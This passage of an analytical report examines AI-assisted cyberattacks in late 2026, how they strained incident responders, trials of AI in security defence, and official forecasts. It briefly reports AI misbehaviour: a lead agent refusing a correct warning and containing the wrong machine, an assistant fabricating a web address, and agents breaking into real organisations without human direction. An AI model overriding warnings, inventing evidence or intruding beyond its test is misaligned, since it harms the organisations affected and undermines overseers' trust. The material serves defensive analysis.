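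Newly disclosed flaws create work even when nobody attacks. After the PHP announcement, customers inundated the security company Armadin with requests asking whether their systems were exposed. A firm that spent three hours checking each of 500 clients would need 1,500 hours for a single announcement, or nearly 38 working weeks for one person. Jack Nelson, security chief at the software company Ivanti, told Sabin that he had slept less than usual that week even though PHP hardly affected his company.

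The overall number of known flaws was also rising. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* cites a 2026 Verizon report in which the median organisation faced roughly 50% more critical flaws than before.

Purported exploits that don't work are another burden. Samantha Lewis, Armadin's head of threat intelligence, said her team spent days sorting through hundreds of supposed ways to attack PHP, many of which failed. Someone with an AI model can produce a convincing but useless exploit in minutes, while a specialist may need hours to show that it doesn't work. Software developers have the same problem with reports of new flaws. The Center for Internet Security says that AI-generated reports have overwhelmed the people who check them, and that the software project curl and a bug-reporting programme run by HackerOne stopped accepting reports as a result. Firms can hire and train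 more people, so the Center's claim that human capacity for triage can't grow is too strong as a general rule, but it is roughly true over the few days in which a company has to decide whether an exploit is real.

The fourth kind of work came from the repairs. Between 11 and 17 November, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault led to the longest nationwide US flight grounding in 25 years. The Associated Press, in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026), reported no evidence of a link between the outages or of a cyberattack. Starks (2026), in *Cyberattack or no, parade of tech outages highlight need for resilient systems*, reported that CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, knew of no cyberattack behind the grounding.

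Starks (2026) reports in *Consensus mounts that tech outages were fueled by patching of AI-discovered vulnerabilities* that officials and lawmakers came to suspect organisations had broken their own systems while rushing to fix flaws found by AI. The director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to such repairs, but Microsoft said its own outage did not stem from AI. Ageing equipment probably makes these failures more likely. Geller (2026) writes in *‘What the hell is going on?’* that businesses will struggle to upgrade old systems not designed for today's threats.

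An outage mainly occupies the people who run the systems, but security staff may have to rule out an attack before anyone can be sure of the cause. Hurried repairs that cause outages can therefore add to responders' work in the same weeks that they prevent intrusions. CISA's deadline for the PHP flaws gave agencies three days to test and install the updates.

More investigators would help with intrusions, but better records of what software a company runs would do more to help responders answer questions about a new flaw, and better testing would prevent some of the outages. Nobody has published how many hours responders spent on each kind of work.

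### How much of the work came from AI agents

The firms' figures don't separate attacks by AI agents from attacks by people, but a rough calculation can put a limit on the agents' share. Kroll recorded 172 incidents in October 2026 for every 100 in October 2025. If AI agents caused the whole increase and none of the other incidents, they caused 72 of the 172, or about 42%. The same calculation gives 21% for Booz Allen and two-thirds for Sygnia.

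The true shares could be lower, because ransomware gangs, ordinary growth in crime and greater vigilance may explain part of the increase. After a month of alarming headlines, companies look harder for intruders and find some that were already there. The shares could also be higher if attackers now use agents for intrusions they would once have carried out by hand. Even a modest share could explain the refusals, because a few extra cases can cause long delays when a team is already near its limit, as in the queueing model.

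A China-linked campaign described by CrowdStrike is direct evidence that agents can create many cases quickly. It began on 17 October and ran for 11 days against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries. One human operator oversaw agents that worked on several targets at once. CrowdStrike confirmed further activity by the attackers at nine organisations, fewer than 5% of those targeted. The other targets may still have needed someone to check whether the attackers had got in.

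By late November, McCarthy and Ramati were tracking a dozen campaigns, one of which they linked, with varying confidence, to activity at more than a dozen organisations. They counted 20 more related incidents that companies disclosed in roughly the three weeks after Read and McCarthy's list. They warn against attributing all this to one attacker, because unrelated groups are using the same freely available software. The campaigns overlapped because the software had spread, and they would have occupied the same responders even if no agents had exchanged messages.

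These accounts are good evidence that people can use AI agents to attack many organisations at once, which fits the NCSC's report that agents mostly exploit old weaknesses faster. They are much weaker evidence that cooperation between agents caused the strain on incident responders. For example, the published summary of the campaign CrowdStrike reported doesn't establish whether agents working on different targets shared what they learned.

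Christiaan Beek, a vice president at Rapid7, is wary of the idea that attackers with AI are overwhelming defenders. He told Reuters that lower-level intrusions were spiking but the number of severe incidents Rapid7 handled had stayed level. He also described a year-long climb in cases, which suggests that October made an existing trend worse. A firm with many more minor cases can still run short of staff, but its clients aren't necessarily suffering more serious damage.

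Governments have been more willing to blame AI. Kobie reports that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said attackers had used AI against the Department for Work and Pensions, and that Canada's government said AI attacks had hit its digital infrastructure. These statements confirm that AI played a part in particular attacks, but not how much of the work agents did or whether the attackers would have succeeded without them.

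Martin's September report is compatible with the accounts of a surge, given their dates. Unit 42 said as early as 27 August that the first waves of threats using AI agents had arrived (Kapko (2026), in *Unit 42 warns AI has shifted balance of power*). Google and Mandiant have traced cases involving agents to late August, and McCarthy and Ramati date the activity they describe from late September. A few early cases could easily have left overall attack numbers unchanged when Martin wrote, particularly since victims often report an intrusion weeks after it starts.

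AI agents probably caused a substantial part of the autumn's increase, given its timing. But EconoTimes notes that the reports of strained capacity do not show that AI explains the wider workload. Google's annual M-Trends report, based on Mandiant's investigations in 2025, found that human mistakes and weaknesses in organisations' systems were behind most successful intrusions. That finding predates the surge, and agents could have a larger role now, because they can exploit human mistakes as readily as people can.

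Attackers may also have reached a human limit. Segal told Reuters that a company agreed to pay a ransomware gang, but the gang replied that it was too busy and would return when it had capacity. This is only one anecdote, but it suggests that some gangs can now break into companies faster than their members can negotiate with the victims.

### Exhaustion, vacancies and detection times

People in the industry describe severe fatigue. "The last month has been the longest year of my life," Timothy told Sabin. Staff at the Japanese telecommunications company NTT complained to a colleague that they were exhausted, and an executive at Veeam described deep sighs and unshaven faces on video calls. Bettencourt said that some of his staff were worn out by the caseload and afraid that the AI tools meant to ease it would replace them.

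These interviews don't establish how common burnout is, because reporters covering a crisis tend to speak to the people it affects most. The industry also had a burnout problem long before October. Better evidence would come from asking a broad sample of responders the same questions before and after the surge, and comparing how many took sick leave or resigned. This evidence would matter most if the surge lasts, and some defenders told Sabin they expect the struggle to continue for another 12 to 18 months.

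Some staff shortages also began before the surge. The Daily Herald reported on an internal CISA memo from November 2025 that put vacancies at about 40% across key mission areas. Deliberate job cuts had contributed, and the agency planned to hire. The memo describes one government agency a year before the latest attacks, so it can't be used to estimate shortages at private firms in late 2026. But it shows that a responder can lack capacity for reasons unrelated to attackers. Marsh says incident numbers are now growing faster than firms can recruit and train people.

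Published detection times are another way to judge how responders are coping. The usual measure is dwell time, the period between an intruder's first access and detection. The large annual studies were too early to cover the autumn surge. M-Trends 2026 covers investigations from 2025, and Unit 42's *Global Incident Response Report 2026* analysed more than 750 earlier major incidents. In *Frontier AI Models and Cybersecurity Readiness*, Mushahwar and Overton cite Unit 42's study and argue that familiar risks are becoming harder to contain within traditional response times. They write for the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, whose clients may need advice after such incidents.

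Both studies draw on cases that a response firm investigated, so they miss intrusions that nobody noticed and most intrusions at organisations too small to hire specialists. If responders turn away more victims, their samples will shift further towards companies with retainers, which are probably better prepared than average.

Read and McCarthy give dates of 4 to 20 October for an incident at Brev, a service owned by Nvidia, and 29 to 31 October for one at the software company Chainstack. If those dates cover the whole of each intrusion, one lasted about eight times as long as the other. Two cases are too few to establish an average, but the first suggests that some intruders still had weeks in which a defender might have stopped them. Extra responders would have been little help at Brev until somebody noticed the intrusion.

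Dwell time can fall even if defenders haven't improved. If an attacker steals a company's files in three hours and then sends a ransom demand, the dwell time is three hours, even though the company detected nothing itself. As agents speed up such attacks, the typical dwell time could fall while the damage grows.

Dwell time also ends at detection, so it leaves out the wait for help. A company that noticed an intruder within an hour on 29 October would lower the average dwell time, even if it then spent three days looking for a response firm with free staff.

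## Trials of AI in cyber defence

AI could shorten the wait for help by letting each responder handle more cases. If it cuts the staff time per case by a share *s*, the number of cases the same staff can handle is multiplied by:

1 ÷ (1 − *s*)

Cutting the time spent on each case by 25% raises a team's capacity by a third, and cutting it by 50% doubles capacity. To keep up with the 30% to 100% rise in breaches that many firms estimated in the Reuters survey, responders would have to cut their time on every case by between 23% and 50%. Some trials report reductions in that range, but only for triage and investigation. If those two steps take half of a team's hours, halving the time spent on them raises the team's capacity by only a third.

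### Sorting alerts

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested a Microsoft product that sorts emails employees have reported as suspicious. 167 security analysts each judged 25 emails. One group worked without AI. Another saw the agent's verdicts, with the emails it classified as malicious at the top of the queue. A third group got the same order without knowing that AI had produced it.

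Analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. That figure assumes nobody reads the emails the agent clears, which is how the product is meant to be used. It also assumes the agent is always right, as it was on the trial's original 93 emails. With a less accurate agent and more malicious emails in the queue, the figure fell to 3.1 times. About four-fifths of the gain came from skipping emails. Analysts who saw the agent's verdicts but still went through the whole queue took about 11% less time, a difference that could be due to chance.

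If the agent misses a fifth of malicious emails and nobody reads the ones it clears, the team can catch 80% at most. But human checking may be a weak safeguard, because the agent's verdict influences the person who checks it. Bono tested this by planting some mistakes in the verdicts. Analysts who saw the verdicts missed 46% of the malicious emails the agent had wrongly cleared, while the group without AI missed 17%. The 25 practitioners interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) worried more about over-reliance on AI than about its inventing facts, and most wanted to keep a person involved.

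Tests of AI on other security alerts have produced very different results. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) used a simulated company, while *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) replayed four days of recorded network activity. The table also includes *SIR-Bench* (2026) and *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), which test AI agents on prepared sets of alerts.

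| Test | Real attacks or attack alerts missed | False alarms removed |
|---|---|---|
| Canale, model without restrictions | 31–44% | 90% |
| Tsegai and colleagues, five common approaches | 40–70% | At least 89% |
| Tsegai and colleagues, their own team of agents | 3% | About 99% |
| *SIR-Bench* | 3% | 73% |
| *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, GPT-5 on one small set | 4% | 100% |

GPT-5 may have done so well partly because the test supplied a file of relevant evidence with each alert. Tsegai and colleagues made their agents search for the evidence, as analysts have to. When a search found nothing, the agents often took this to mean the alert was harmless, although they might have searched in the wrong place. Asking an agent to review its own decision made the results worse. In one approach, the review corrected 16 mistakes and introduced 79 new ones.

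Their own design avoids this by dividing the work among four agents. One plans the investigation and proposes a decision, another runs the searches, a third challenges the proposal and a fourth makes the final judgement. The design also worked well with a small open-weight model, which suggests that how the work was organised mattered more than how powerful the model was.

The data were unusually easy to sort, however. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 were of two kinds, both about web-server errors, and none of the 1,022 harmless alerts was of either kind. A rule that escalated only those two kinds would have missed 2% of the attack alerts and raised no false alarms. A test that one rule can solve is weak evidence about harder cases, even though nobody could have known to choose that rule beforehand. Only two of the alerts came from an intruder gaining wider permissions, the kind of activity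 that matters most once someone is inside.

Even a good filter leaves analysts with mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. The earlier example had 99 genuine alerts and 9,999 false ones. A filter with the error rates in *SIR-Bench* would leave 96 genuine alerts and about 2,660 false ones. Analysts would have 73% fewer alerts to read, but fewer than 4% of those left would be genuine.

Canale found that restricting which alerts the model may close helps. In one version of the system, a fixed rule sent the highest-risk alerts straight to analysts, and Gemini 4 decided the rest. It wrongly closed none of the 25 attacks left to it in the first three simulations, but it wrongly closed four in three new simulations.

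### Investigating what remains

Investigation takes longer than triage, so the same percentage saving frees more staff time. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025) randomly assigned 148 people to investigate two alerts with or without an AI product. Those with AI finished 45% faster on one alert and 61% faster on the other, and were 22% and 29% more accurate. Dropzone AI, which makes the product, supported the study, although the alliance says the company had no influence on its content. The participants also worked on prepared cases, without the interruptions of a normal shift.

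Casoria and colleagues cite smaller and less consistent gains in earlier research. In one randomised trial, analysts worked 22% to 26% faster with AI, but experts were about 26% slower on a response task. Experts may lose more time checking an AI's suggestions than they save by using them. Among working security teams, AI assistance was associated with incident resolution times about 30% shorter, but teams that adopt AI may also be faster for other reasons.

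*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of an AI assistant in a university's security operations centre. Two researchers worked there as analysts for 14 months and built the assistant, which gathers evidence and drafts reports. It could read records but not change anything. Experienced analysts, most of them students, then used it on 108 real tickets.

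The three heaviest users saved an estimated 30% to 50% of their time. One of them took a median of 9.9 minutes per ticket, compared with a guess of 10 to 20 minutes by hand. The analysts estimated the manual times from memory and chose which tickets to give the assistant, so the true saving could be smaller. It could also be larger, because the recorded times include interruptions.

Analysts kept at least some of the assistant's text in 91% of the tickets but agreed with its verdict in only 67%. Of the 40 alerts the assistant had called uncertain, analysts closed 26 as harmless. Fifteen of those involved a kind of network tunnel that looks suspicious in isolation but, as the analysts knew, is ordinary on a campus where students run their own devices. The assistant lacked this context. On another ticket, the assistant made up a suspicious web address, and an analyst discovered the fabrication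 only by asking where the address had come from.

The analysts barely used the assistant until the researchers had it attach screenshots from the original sources, so that the analysts could trust its results without repeating every search. In the last four weeks, they used it for about 48% of the centre's tickets. Making results easier to check may therefore increase a centre's capacity as much as making the model more accurate, because an analyst who repeats the whole investigation saves no time.

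### Writing rules and hunting for intruders

Software can raise an alert only if someone has given it a way to recognise the attack, such as a detection rule. *CTI-REALM* (Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft benchmark, tests whether AI can write these rules. It gives a model reports about known attacks and logs from a network where researchers have carried out those attacks. The model has to find the relevant report, explore the logs and write a rule that picks out the malicious activity.

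Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of the 16 model configurations, with 0.637 out of 1 across 50 tasks. Intermediate steps such as finding the right logs make up 35% of the score, so it is not the share of detection rules that worked. The average score was 0.585 on Linux machines but 0.282 on cloud services, where the model had to connect several steps recorded in different places. Newer models may do better. Chakraborty and colleagues didn't test the rules against the volume of activity in a real company. A rule that catches the attack but also fires on thousands of harmless events would add to the triage queue.

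When no detection rule fires, analysts have to hunt for intruders without an alert. Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn’t ready to replace cybersecurity jobs* describes a test by the security company Simbian in which all 11 models failed. To pass, a model had to find more than half of the malicious activity in every category of attack. AI therefore seems more useful for working through a queue of alerts than for finding intrusions that didn't trigger one.

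### Automated containment

An automatic response can stop an intruder before an analyst has opened the alert, but it can also cut off something harmless. In *OpenSec*, Barnes (2026) gave four late-2025 models control of containment in 40 simulated incidents each. The models could isolate machines, block websites and reset accounts. Some of the evidence was deliberately misleading.

All four models identified the real threat when they acted, but they often acted against harmless targets too. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took at least one wrong containment action in 45% of incidents, and GPT-5.2 did so in 82.5%. A response team would have to undo these mistakes. GPT-5.2 was also the quickest to act, so a faster response can be a sign of worse judgement.

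Whether a mistake is acceptable depends on what it costs. Let *p* be the probability that a machine is compromised and *C* the cost of isolating it if it is harmless. Let *L* be the damage avoided by isolating a compromised machine immediately instead of waiting for a person. Automatic isolation is worthwhile on average if:

*p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *L*)

If isolating an office laptop wastes £200 of someone's time, and leaving a compromised one connected costs £20,000, software should isolate the laptop when the chance of compromise is above about 1%. For a payroll server the day before payday, both costs might be £100,000, so the threshold would be 50%. If an analyst is free to look within five minutes, the cost of waiting is only the extra damage an intruder could do in that time, which makes automatic action less attractive. The case for automatic action is strongest when attackers are fast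 or analysts are busy.

Using several agents doesn't guarantee better decisions. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes a simulated incident in which the lead agent contained the wrong machine. Another agent correctly identified the compromised machine and warned the lead agent of the mistake, but the lead agent refused to change the target. A single case can't show how common such failures are, but it shows that a correct warning may not help if the agent receiving it can ignore it.

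### Whether attackers can use AI more freely

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argues that the consequences of mistakes give attackers an advantage. In *One does not simply defend agentically*, a September 2026 post that Martin reported on, he writes that attackers can easily tell whether an action has worked, because their program either runs or doesn't. AI agents are good at tasks with such clear feedback. A defender who changes a firewall rule may never find out whether the change stopped anyone.

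A failed defensive action can also shut down the company it was supposed to protect, whereas a failed attack may have no effect. Chismon writes that a botched defence may look much like an attack to the company's directors, except that they can complain to the defender. He concludes that a person has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it.

The trials support this argument as it applies to changes to live systems. Barnes' models often applied containment measures to the wrong thing, and the AI defenders in Balassone and colleagues' matches often failed to keep services running while they repaired weaknesses. But attackers don't always get clear signals either. The operators of the 2025 espionage campaign, for example, had to check what Claude reported. An attacker's failures can also set off alarms, although the attacker can usually move on to another target.

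The argument is weaker for defensive work that doesn't touch live systems. An agent can search a copy of the code or a test version of the network without interrupting anyone, and it can check whether a known attack still works after a repair. But researchers measure attack more often than defence. CTI-REALM was the only one of about fifteen benchmarks in Epoch AI's cyber index that explicitly tested defence, so progress by defenders could easily go unnoticed.

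Chismon suggests that organisations start with low-risk uses of AI, such as summarising threat reports, and judge each proposed automation by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Isolating one laptop is a good candidate for automation by these criteria because it affects one person and someone can quickly reconnect it. Changing a company's main firewall is a poor one, since a mistake could affect everyone and might be hard to diagnose.

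The NCSC is nevertheless planning a more ambitious system called Cyber Shield. Computer Weekly reports that its agents would look for weaknesses and defend against them "without necessarily needing human intervention". Chismon considers making such actions safe an unsolved problem, and the agency plans to publish a research agenda on it. The plan is therefore not evidence that defenders can do this now.

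### Finding flaws before attackers do

Defenders have advantages that Chismon's argument leaves out. They know their own network, can prepare it before an attack and can fix flaws before anyone exploits them. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, which presents joint work with the NCSC, lists such preparation among the ways AI can help defenders. According to a commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, attackers and defenders both ended up with earlier tools for automating hacking, and the greatest disruption often comes before defenders have adapted.

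Two British trials tested AI in cyber defence on real systems. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a month of weekly sessions in which staff from nine government organisations used AI to search their published code. Each team designed its own method. One team analysed the code in six stages, using each stage to challenge the conclusions of the previous one, and a person then checked every finding. Another gave the models results from conventional scanning programs as leads.

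The teams reported 407 findings, including critical weaknesses that could have exposed data or let an outsider run programs on government systems. They fixed all the critical ones and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407. The models' tokens cost £13,000, or about £32 per finding.

That price excludes the time staff spent checking and repairing what the models found. If each finding took two hours at £50 an hour, staff time would cost £40,700, about three times as much as the tokens. Some findings were also already known and under control. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre warns that "Finding isn't the same as fixing" and that agents produce possible flaws far faster than people can validate them.

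AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week search of a test version of AISI's research platform that contained no real data. Staff tried three methods. They had a model read the source code, let an agent explore the system with an ordinary researcher's access, and had a security specialist direct a model and approve each action.

Reading the code was the easiest method to start and produced the most reports of serious flaws, but it also took the most staff time. Many of the reports exaggerated the danger or overlooked protections elsewhere in the system, and AISI's most experienced engineers had to sort them. The other two methods produced more reliable results because the agents had to demonstrate that a weakness was usable. Agents using each of these methods found a way for an ordinary user to reach other people's data by linking five steps. One model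 found it for less than £150 in tokens, and the whole project used less than £1,000.

AISI fixed the problem before anyone is known to have exploited it, which fits the optimistic argument. But an intruder with the same access could have run the same search, and one of AISI's two alerting systems would have raised no alert. The more advanced system flagged some of the agents' behaviour.

Neither trial compared organisations that used AI with similar ones that didn't, so neither can show how many intrusions the repairs prevented. The government teams could also call on specialists from AISI and the NCSC, while a small company may have nobody who can judge a model's report. *Securing the age of AI*, a BCS interview with GCHQ (the NCSC's parent intelligence agency), identifies a divide between organisations that can adopt AI for defence and those that can't as the biggest emerging risk.

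### Reducing the number of incidents

Preventing incidents shortens response times about as effectively as adding staff. The hypothetical team that can close 10 cases a day takes two days to close each case when 9.5 arrive daily. It can cut that time to half a day either by preventing 1.5 cases a day or by raising its capacity to 11.5. Prevention also spares the victims any damage.

Disconnecting systems from the internet gives attackers fewer targets. The best evidence that this helps is indirect. The automated campaign that SOCRadar discovered broke into about 9% of the websites it scanned. If each site had an independent 9% chance of being breached, an organisation with 20 exposed sites would have an 85% chance of at least one breach, and an organisation with five would have a 38% chance. Sites run by the same organisation often share weaknesses, so the real difference is probably smaller.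 Closing the worst-maintained sites first should help most.

Installing security patches sooner gives attackers less time to use a known flaw. Epoch AI argues that organisations would have to patch much faster to avoid a large rise in successful attacks if models like Mythos became widely available. Yun and colleagues' simulation supports this, although faster repair didn't prevent all the extra exploitation. Hurried patching can also break working systems, as officials suspect happened in November, so organisations also need faster testing and an easy way to undo a bad update.

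Dividing a network into sections can confine an intruder to one of them, as it may have done on the military range. But GPT-6.2 Astra eventually got through the divisions in Zero Energy every time, so they may be most useful for slowing an intruder down, which helps only if someone is monitoring the network. Replacing default passwords is cheaper than dividing the network, and it was the defence that worked best in Balassone and colleagues' runs.

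There is least evidence for tested recovery, which means practising restoring systems from backups before an attack. NI Cyber Security Centre's *How Frontier AI Is Changing Cybersecurity* advises organisations to have a tested response plan, but none of the trials above measured how much time such practice saves. The potential gain is large because recovery can take weeks. If recovery takes up 60% of a team's hours, halving it would raise the team's capacity by 43%, while halving a triage step that takes up 10% would raise it by only 5%. Reliable recovery would also make automatic containment safer, since staff could quickly restore a system that software had wrongly shut down.

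## Official assessments and forecasts

Governments must plan their defences before all the evidence is in, so they rely partly on expert judgement. Official analysts can draw on secret intelligence and undisclosed incidents. Outsiders can't check that material, but they can compare the forecasts with later events, and several from 2025 and 2026 are now old enough for that.

### The view in February 2026

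The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the scientific evidence on general-purpose AI published in February 2026, concluded that AI could help with many steps of an attack but couldn't reliably carry out a long, multi-stage one without people. According to TechInformed, the evidence included research in which agents ran irrelevant commands, lost track of what they were doing and couldn't recover from simple errors. The report also covered the espionage campaign in which AI did an estimated 80% to 90% of the work, but noted that "fully autonomous, end-to-end attacks have not been reported."

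AI was already good at some isolated tasks. In a US government contest in August 2025, AI systems found 54 of 63 planted flaws, or 86%, according to TechInformed. An agent with that success rate at each step and no retries would complete a 32-step intrusion less than 1% of the time.

The February judgement about reliability fitted the models of the time but was soon out of date. In April, Claude Mythos Preview finished a simulated intrusion in some runs, and by December two OpenAI models had finished a harder one in every completed run. Nobody was defending those networks, so the judgement may still hold where a competent team is monitoring the network.

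The remark that nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack was weak evidence that none had happened. Claude had broken into a real organisation's system during a faulty test in January, but Anthropic didn't find out until August. The agents that entered Hugging Face in July also had no person directing them. Whether these intrusions count as attacks depends on whether an attack requires human intent.

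Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, objected that the lack of full autonomy "doesn't remove the risk", because AI already lets less skilled people carry out more attacks. The attacks reported that autumn supported his objection more than the finding. People still chose the targets, but responders were busier, and a response team has much the same work to do whether a person or an agent was in charge of the attack.

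### The Five Eyes alert

On 22 June, the heads of six cyber security agencies from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would fundamentally transform cyber attack and defence within months rather than years.

The six agencies gave no evidence and, according to CyberScoop's *Intel agencies*, didn't refer to secret sources either. Their agreement is weaker support than six independent assessments would be, because they share intelligence and may all have relied on the same material. They didn't mention AI agents or coordination. On incident response, they told leaders to assume that breaches will occur, rehearse their plans and concentrate on fast containment and recovery, but they didn't say whether there would be enough responders to do this.

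The warning's accuracy is hard to judge because the agencies gave no probability, no number of months and no measure of transformation. It has held up well as a forecast of what the best models could do. It also looks fairly good as a forecast of attacks, because the NCSC later said that a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks began in September. CyberScoop took the warning to mean that the public would have access to advanced hacking models within the year, but the agencies didn't write that. Whether it comes true depends largely on open-weight models.

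### What "unlikely" means

The NCSC's formal assessments are easier to check because its analysts express probability in words with fixed meanings. *Explaining uncertainty in UK intelligence assessment* defines "unlikely" as a probability of about 25% to 35%, "likely" as 55% to 75%, "highly likely" as 80% to 90%, and "almost certain" as 95% or more. Analysts rate their confidence separately, so a probability of 30% may be based on excellent evidence or on very little.

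The first three forecasts in the table come from the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, gave the fourth in a June 2026 lecture, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. The last two come from the NCSC's November 2026 annual review.

| Forecast | Term | Probability | Position in December 2026 |
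|---|---|---|---|
| Fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks, to 2027 | Unlikely | 25–35% | Achieved in tests without defenders |
| More kinds of attacker get AI intrusion tools | Highly likely | 80–90% | Happened |
| Attackers exploit newly disclosed flaws even sooner, by 2027 | Almost certain | 95% or more | Unclear |
| Attackers use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale, by 2028 | Likely | 55–75% | Apparently under way |
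| Ransomware attack on critical infrastructure with AI-powered malware, by 2028 | Highly likely | 80–90% | Open |
| China, Russia and other states routinely use AI in cyber operations, by 2028 | Highly likely | 80–90% | Open |

The NCSC's forecast about fully automated attacks is the most relevant, and it's debatable whether it has failed. The forecast covered the "development" of such attacks, and AISI's tests arguably count as development. But the NCSC didn't define "advanced", and people still supervised the real attacks reported in 2026.

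Even a clear failure would be only modest evidence against the NCSC's judgement. If its probabilities are accurate, about three in ten of the events it calls unlikely should happen. In May 2025, the NCSC put the chance of this event at about 30%. If a critic had put it at 80% and the event then happened, that outcome would have been about 2.7 times as likely under the critic's estimate as under the NCSC's.

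The NCSC then wrote, without giving a probability, that skilled attackers "will need to remain in the loop". This claim is harder to defend, because if there was a 30% chance of full automation, it couldn't also be certain that people would still be needed.

The forecast about disclosed flaws is unclear because the NCSC had already found that attackers were exploiting such flaws within days. Within five days of the security updates for the PHP flaws, CISA had confirmed that attackers were exploiting them. That is fast, but one case isn't enough to show that the usual time has fallen since 2025.

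The NCSC's latest full assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, covers the period to 2028. It draws on classified intelligence as well as industry, academic and public sources, so outsiders will have to judge it largely by whether its forecasts come true. Its deadline, "by 2028", could mean the start or the end of that year.

### The warning of an unprecedented rise

When Horne launched the annual review on 3 November, he warned that Britain faced the "real prospect of an unprecedented rise in the number of cyber incidents" within months. "Real prospect" isn't a term on the probability scale, so readers can't tell whether he meant 30% or 90%.

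*UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the cyber chief's main evidence was the number of flaws that software makers were repairing. According to the article, some companies were fixing hundreds in one update, and the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had received more than a thousand fixes in a month. Officials acknowledged that experts hadn't yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

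Three weeks later, the NCSC reported that AI-assisted attacks had been rising since September. Horne's warning therefore looks right so far, but perhaps not for the reason he gave. He had counted flaws that software makers had just found, whereas the attacks the NCSC described used known weaknesses that organisations had not fixed.

The review's figures stop at the end of August, so they can't test the warning. *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks over the year, of which 337 needed its support and 80 were nationally significant. The NCSC also alerted 8,500 organisations to signs of a possible compromise, more than four times the number of attacks reported to it. Someone at each organisation should have investigated, but the figures don't show how many did or how long it took.

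The figures are also hard to compare with earlier ones. The previous annual review counted 204 nationally significant incidents, and TechRound reports that Horne called the total "fairly steady" at a conference in April 2026. The count has since fallen to 80, so either serious incidents dropped sharply after April or the NCSC changed how it counts them. Computer Weekly gives a figure of 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers between January and May alone, which would be 59% of the year's 337 supported incidents if the NCSC counted both in the same way.

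The NCSC's spending plans suggest that it doesn't expect people to keep up unaided. The government has allocated £60 million to the first phase of Cyber Shield, the planned network of defensive AI agents, which will concentrate on detecting and blocking attacks. The NCSC believes that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders", because they control their own systems and can monitor and change them, but says they will have to invest to benefit from this. That is more optimistic than the view of the NCSC's Dave Chismon that mistakes harm defenders more than they do attackers.

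### The call of 1 December

On the day AISI published its Zero Energy results, the NCSC urged organisations to reassess their risks. In the NCSC post *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, Peter Haigh argues that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations."

Unlike the Five Eyes agencies, the NCSC could cite a specific public test. The test is a good reason to stop assuming that a long intrusion needs a skilled person. However, AISI ran it without defenders and with the models' safeguards off, so an organisation revising its risk assessment would also have to consider who can use such a model.

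### How soon others get the same abilities

Safeguards matter much less with open-weight models, because anyone can download a model, remove its safeguards and run it where the developer cannot monitor it. Forecasts about criminals' use of AI therefore depend on how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. The 4-month figure comes from 70 self-contained tasks. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026 and the best open-weight model at the time of testing, did about as well on them as Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026. The 7-month figure comes from AISI's cyber ranges, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025.

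DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model, trailed by about five months on the tasks but did worse on the 32-step range than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older. AISI treats the range comparison as weaker evidence because it has few ranges. AISI also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it can't follow a long plan. CyberScoop gives a similar figure of 6 to 8 months, but for open models' lag in general rather than in hacking ability.

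The lag in months between open and closed models can shrink while the difference in ability grows. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, while newer closed models nearly finished the range, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. AISI warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. With a seven-month lag, an open model should have matched Mythos Preview by about November. If none has, the lag at that level is already around eight months. AISI planned to test Kimi K3, an open model due in late July, and the result might give an early indication.

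By the same arithmetic, an open equivalent of GPT-6.2 Astra, which was released in mid-November, would arrive between March and June 2027. Even with a lag of a full year, it would arrive in November 2027. The NCSC's forecasts for 2028 therefore don't require open models to catch up unusually fast, although the forecasts would look less plausible if open models couldn't reproduce the recent jumps at all.

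Cost matters as well as ability. AISI estimates that a full-length attempt at a range costs about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For $10,000, an attacker could make about 120 attempts with Opus 4.5 or 8,400 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Most of the DeepSeek attempts would stop early, but they could still create work for responders.

### Old weaknesses or new abilities

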